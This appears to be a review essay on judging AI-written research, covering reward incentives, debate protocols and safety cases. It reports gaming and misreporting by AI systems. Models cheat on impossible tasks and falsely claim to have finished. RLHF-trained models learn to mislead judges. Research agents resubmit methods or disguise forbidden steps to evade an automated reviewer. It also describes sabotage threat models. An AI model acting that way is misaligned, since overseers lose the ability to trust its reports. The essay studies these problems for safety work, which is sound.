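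The AI reviewers raised only 32–36% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised, and most of the problems they raised were ones the human reviewers had not. Some were in code that ran without an error message but computed the wrong thing. In one kind of disease model, a variable meant to count new infections counted recoveries. Some students ran a calculation on simulated data when they meant to use the real data, which made the reported benchmark meaningless. Others loaded their data in reverse order, or set the trading year to 365 days when a year of stock trading has about 252.

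All four AI reviewers missed 271 of the problems that humans raised. More than half of these were about what a result meant or whether the argument held together. For instance, a human might notice that the data could not determine a parameter, or that the authors had drawn a positive conclusion from a *p*-value that didn't support it.

Lee and colleagues used AI agents to match the two sets of comments. They checked some of the matches and judged 75% clearly right and 7% wrong. They describe the new problems that the AI reviewers raised as plausible, but didn't verify all of them. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the individual cases are informative. Five student reviewers could have opened the file and seen that the variable counted recoveries, and none reported it. Several careful readers can miss an error that someone else might find, so a judge should try a different kind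 of reviewer before concluding that nobody can locate it.

### AI-written papers judged by the original researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write entire papers. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent that couldn't see the paper. The original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, then reviewed what the agent wrote. Ordinary peer review would have been a much less reliable test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions.

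One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data on which a model for tables worked well. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little human help. The original authors were confident in rejecting both papers, which they scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

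The faults were easy to identify. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general claim. The human and AI reviewers of the paper on personas also raised the same objection, that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

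Locating the faults didn't lead to better papers. The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the AI reviews listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A human judge given forty objections of unequal importance could easily do the same.

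The logs also contain two small lessons about replication. The agent working on personas had a headline claim that looked sound until the agent gave a rival method the same training budget. That comparison overturned the claim without the agent having to find a mistake in the earlier experiments. In the other project, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found that the error was in the replication.

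Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check, caught it each time. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, but it found real data where the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

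Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have released the reviews and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

The AI reviewers were right to reject these two papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, so the repeat should include some good papers.

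## How acceptance rules shape the reward for AI-written research

A judge often has to give a verdict on research that nobody has managed to refute or fully verify. If developers train the AI system on that verdict, how the judge treats unresolved work affects what the system learns to write.

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 long derivations, 200 of which reach false conclusions, and critics expose the flaw in 60 (30%) of the false ones. A judge who accepts every unrefuted derivation accepts 940, of which 140 (about 15%) are false. If the judge had accepted all 1,000 unread, 20% would have been false, so the critics helped only modestly.

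A stricter judge accepts only derivations that someone has fully verified. If a quarter of the 800 true derivations can be fully verified, the judge accepts only those 200 and rejects the other 600 true ones. In debate theory terms, the first judge gives up soundness and the stricter judge gives up completeness.

The two judges disagree only about the 740 unresolved derivations, of which 600 are true and 140 false. A judge could also give each one partial credit, say 0.81 points because 81% are true, or leave them out of training. The table shows what each kind of derivation earns.

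| What the judge does with unresolved work | True, verified | True, unresolved | False, exposed | False, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives partial credit | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Leaves it out of training | 1 | no reward signal | 0 | no reward signal |

In every row, unresolved work earns the same reward whether it is true or false, because the judge can't tell the difference. Fixing this requires better checking rather than a different acceptance rule.

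Under the first rule, the share of accepted derivations that are false also rises as problems get harder. If 600 of the 1,000 derivations were false and critics still exposed 30% of them, 420 of the 820 accepted derivations (51%) would be false.

### Requiring a set amount of evidence

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a rule between these extremes. A person checks details of an AI system's argument for a claim one at a time, and each passed check counts as evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the budget of checks runs out. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers.

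Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but gives a true claim another chance to fail. How much this matters depends on the argument. For example, if each check has a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim, requiring a claim to pass eleven checks brings the chance of accepting a false one below 5%. With the same eleven checks, a judge who wrongly sees a fault in 1% of sound steps would still accept a true claim about 90% of the time.

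When a long argument depends on every step being correct and may have a single flaw, the judge would have to check nearly every step. Because of false alarms, a judge following this rule would then reject nearly all such arguments, including almost every correct one.

### What each rule encourages

Training can favour hidden flaws even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose critics find the flaw 55% of the time in half of the 200 false derivations and 5% of the time in the other half, an average of 30%. The judge accepts every derivation in which critics find no flaw. After each round of training, the system writes each kind of derivation in proportion to how many of that kind the judge accepted.

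| Rounds of training | Derivations that are false | False derivations that critics expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 21% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 10% |

Training here cuts the share of false derivations by almost half. But most of the improvement comes from flaws that critics were already good at finding, and after three rounds about 90% of the remaining false derivations have flaws that critics were not good at finding. At that point 106 of every 1,000 derivations are still false, but exposed flaws have dropped from 60 per 1,000 to about 10, so somebody who counted only exposed flaws might conclude that the system hardly makes mistakes any more.

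The example also assumes that the system can always write a true derivation instead. If it can't solve a problem, it can either admit failure and earn nothing or write a false derivation, which earns an average of 0.45 points if the flaw is easy to find and 0.95 if it is hard to find.

Current models already behave badly on such problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

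Developers could subtract points for exposed flaws, but if critics expose a flaw only 5% of the time, the penalty has to be 19 times the reward to bring the average score for a false derivation down to zero. If critics also wrongly find flaws in 5% of true derivations, the same penalty brings the average score for a true derivation down to zero as well.

Accepting only verified work removes the incentive to hide flaws, as long as the verification is reliable. The system then learns to make claims that somebody can verify. In mathematics this may be what people want, because it rewards the system for supplying a Lean proof. In the bus-pass study, however, the system would do best to report how employment changed in each town, which anyone can recalculate, and to avoid the government's question of whether the passes caused the change.

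Bowkis and colleagues argue that approval-based training will concentrate the errors in AI-written safety research among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no model is scheming. They expect some errors to be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also worry that reviewers facing large volumes of work will rush. They give examples but do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

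They see two alternatives to training directly on human approval of hard-to-judge work. One is to train on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to harder work, much like leaving unresolved derivations out of training. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without judging the harder work. The other is scalable oversight, including debate.

### Experiments on training for approval

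Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained to predict human judgements. The reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

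| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness, and it left the wrong programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

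The figures in the table are now in doubt, so they are poor evidence of how strong the effect is. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. It also reports that a corrected version of one experiment gave no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, according to a commenter on a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, who wasn't persuaded.

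The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. In their abstract, they call this clearly true in theory and say it has also happened in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes an incentive to manipulate users who are vulnerable to it. In another experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

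Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can counteract the incentive. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider this small gain from the critic less important than accuracy staying near its peak. Staying near the peak matters on tasks without an answer key, where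 developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

This worked only because the researchers penalised critiques that exceeded a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge by default. They also admit that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated objection. The judge only had to decide whether a final answer was right, so the study provides little evidence about long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find.

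### Judges who make the same mistake

Random errors by judges tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but shared errors don't. If 60% of people misjudge a certain type of claim, a majority vote of 101 people gets it wrong about 98% of the time. Training then rewards arguments that end in claims of that type.

Debate may pass such a bias on. A reader raised this problem with the designers of prover-estimator debate, using the example of judges who consider any negatively phrased claim improbable. The prover could phrase its subclaims to exploit the bias. The estimator could try to predict the judges' answers, but if those contradicted each other, the prover could show that the estimator either disagreed with the judges or was inconsistent.

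Irving replied that the first question is whether a full examination of every argument, with human judgement at every leaf, would give safe answers even with small errors. The second is whether debate training reproduces those answers. Systematic bias can make the full examination give a wrong answer, which a perfect debate protocol would then reproduce. He thought better protocols might withstand some kinds of bias, and called the problem a big one. His own example was safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

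### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. One danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results.

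The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. The safety case therefore needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full examination that Irving described. Buhl and colleagues named obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, because a debate might miss a hidden flaw that a full examination would find. They expected prover-estimator debate to solve this problem if the arguments are stable, but they had no evidence yet that the arguments would be stable, so they left that part of the safety case blank.

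According to the safety case sketch, a lack of stability wouldn't make the system unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer, as under the strict judge's rule. The sketch acknowledges that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if many relevant questions were unstable. It also assumes that judges' shared errors are limited, that a few wrong answers can't do serious harm, and that the agent doesn't avoid trying strategies that training would reward. It concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

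Its rule for the finished paper is to debate it several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 70% chance of passing each debate and the results were independent, it would pass ten in a row about 3% of the time. But if nobody can locate the flaw, the tenth debate may miss it for the same reason the first did. The rule would also reject a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate about 40% of the time over ten debates, if the results were independent.

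A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the sketch, drew attention to how people combine results. Ten papers may all report that a new model is safe while relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten papers have a 10% chance of losing their support together, however carefully each was done. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight protocols don't handle such shared uncertainty well.

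*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after its development, whereas safety cases in established safety-critical industries help people consider hazards throughout a system's life.

### Scoring research by its results

Developers can avoid judging an argument if they can measure whether its conclusion works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). An agent proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small model. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the fault. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged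 the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents, in case a method did well only on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. The top method for each fault beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The best methods generally also reduced the fault in open-ended conversations and in larger models.

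The agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Selecting research by its score can give agents an incentive to cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

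Each agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results, and another model checked that the paper matched the code. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. The explanation can still be wrong, because a method can work for reasons its author has misunderstood. Somebody who wants to use the method on a very different model may need the right explanation, and would then have to judge the agent's argument.

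The scores also leave out harms that no benchmark measures and faults that nobody has discovered yet. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which makes them much slower to measure. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Someone also has to decide whether a deception benchmark predicts deception in real use, which a higher score can't show. In this study, people had chosen and validated the benchmarks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to start designing such measures themselves. A flaw in one measure would then affect all later research that uses it as a target.
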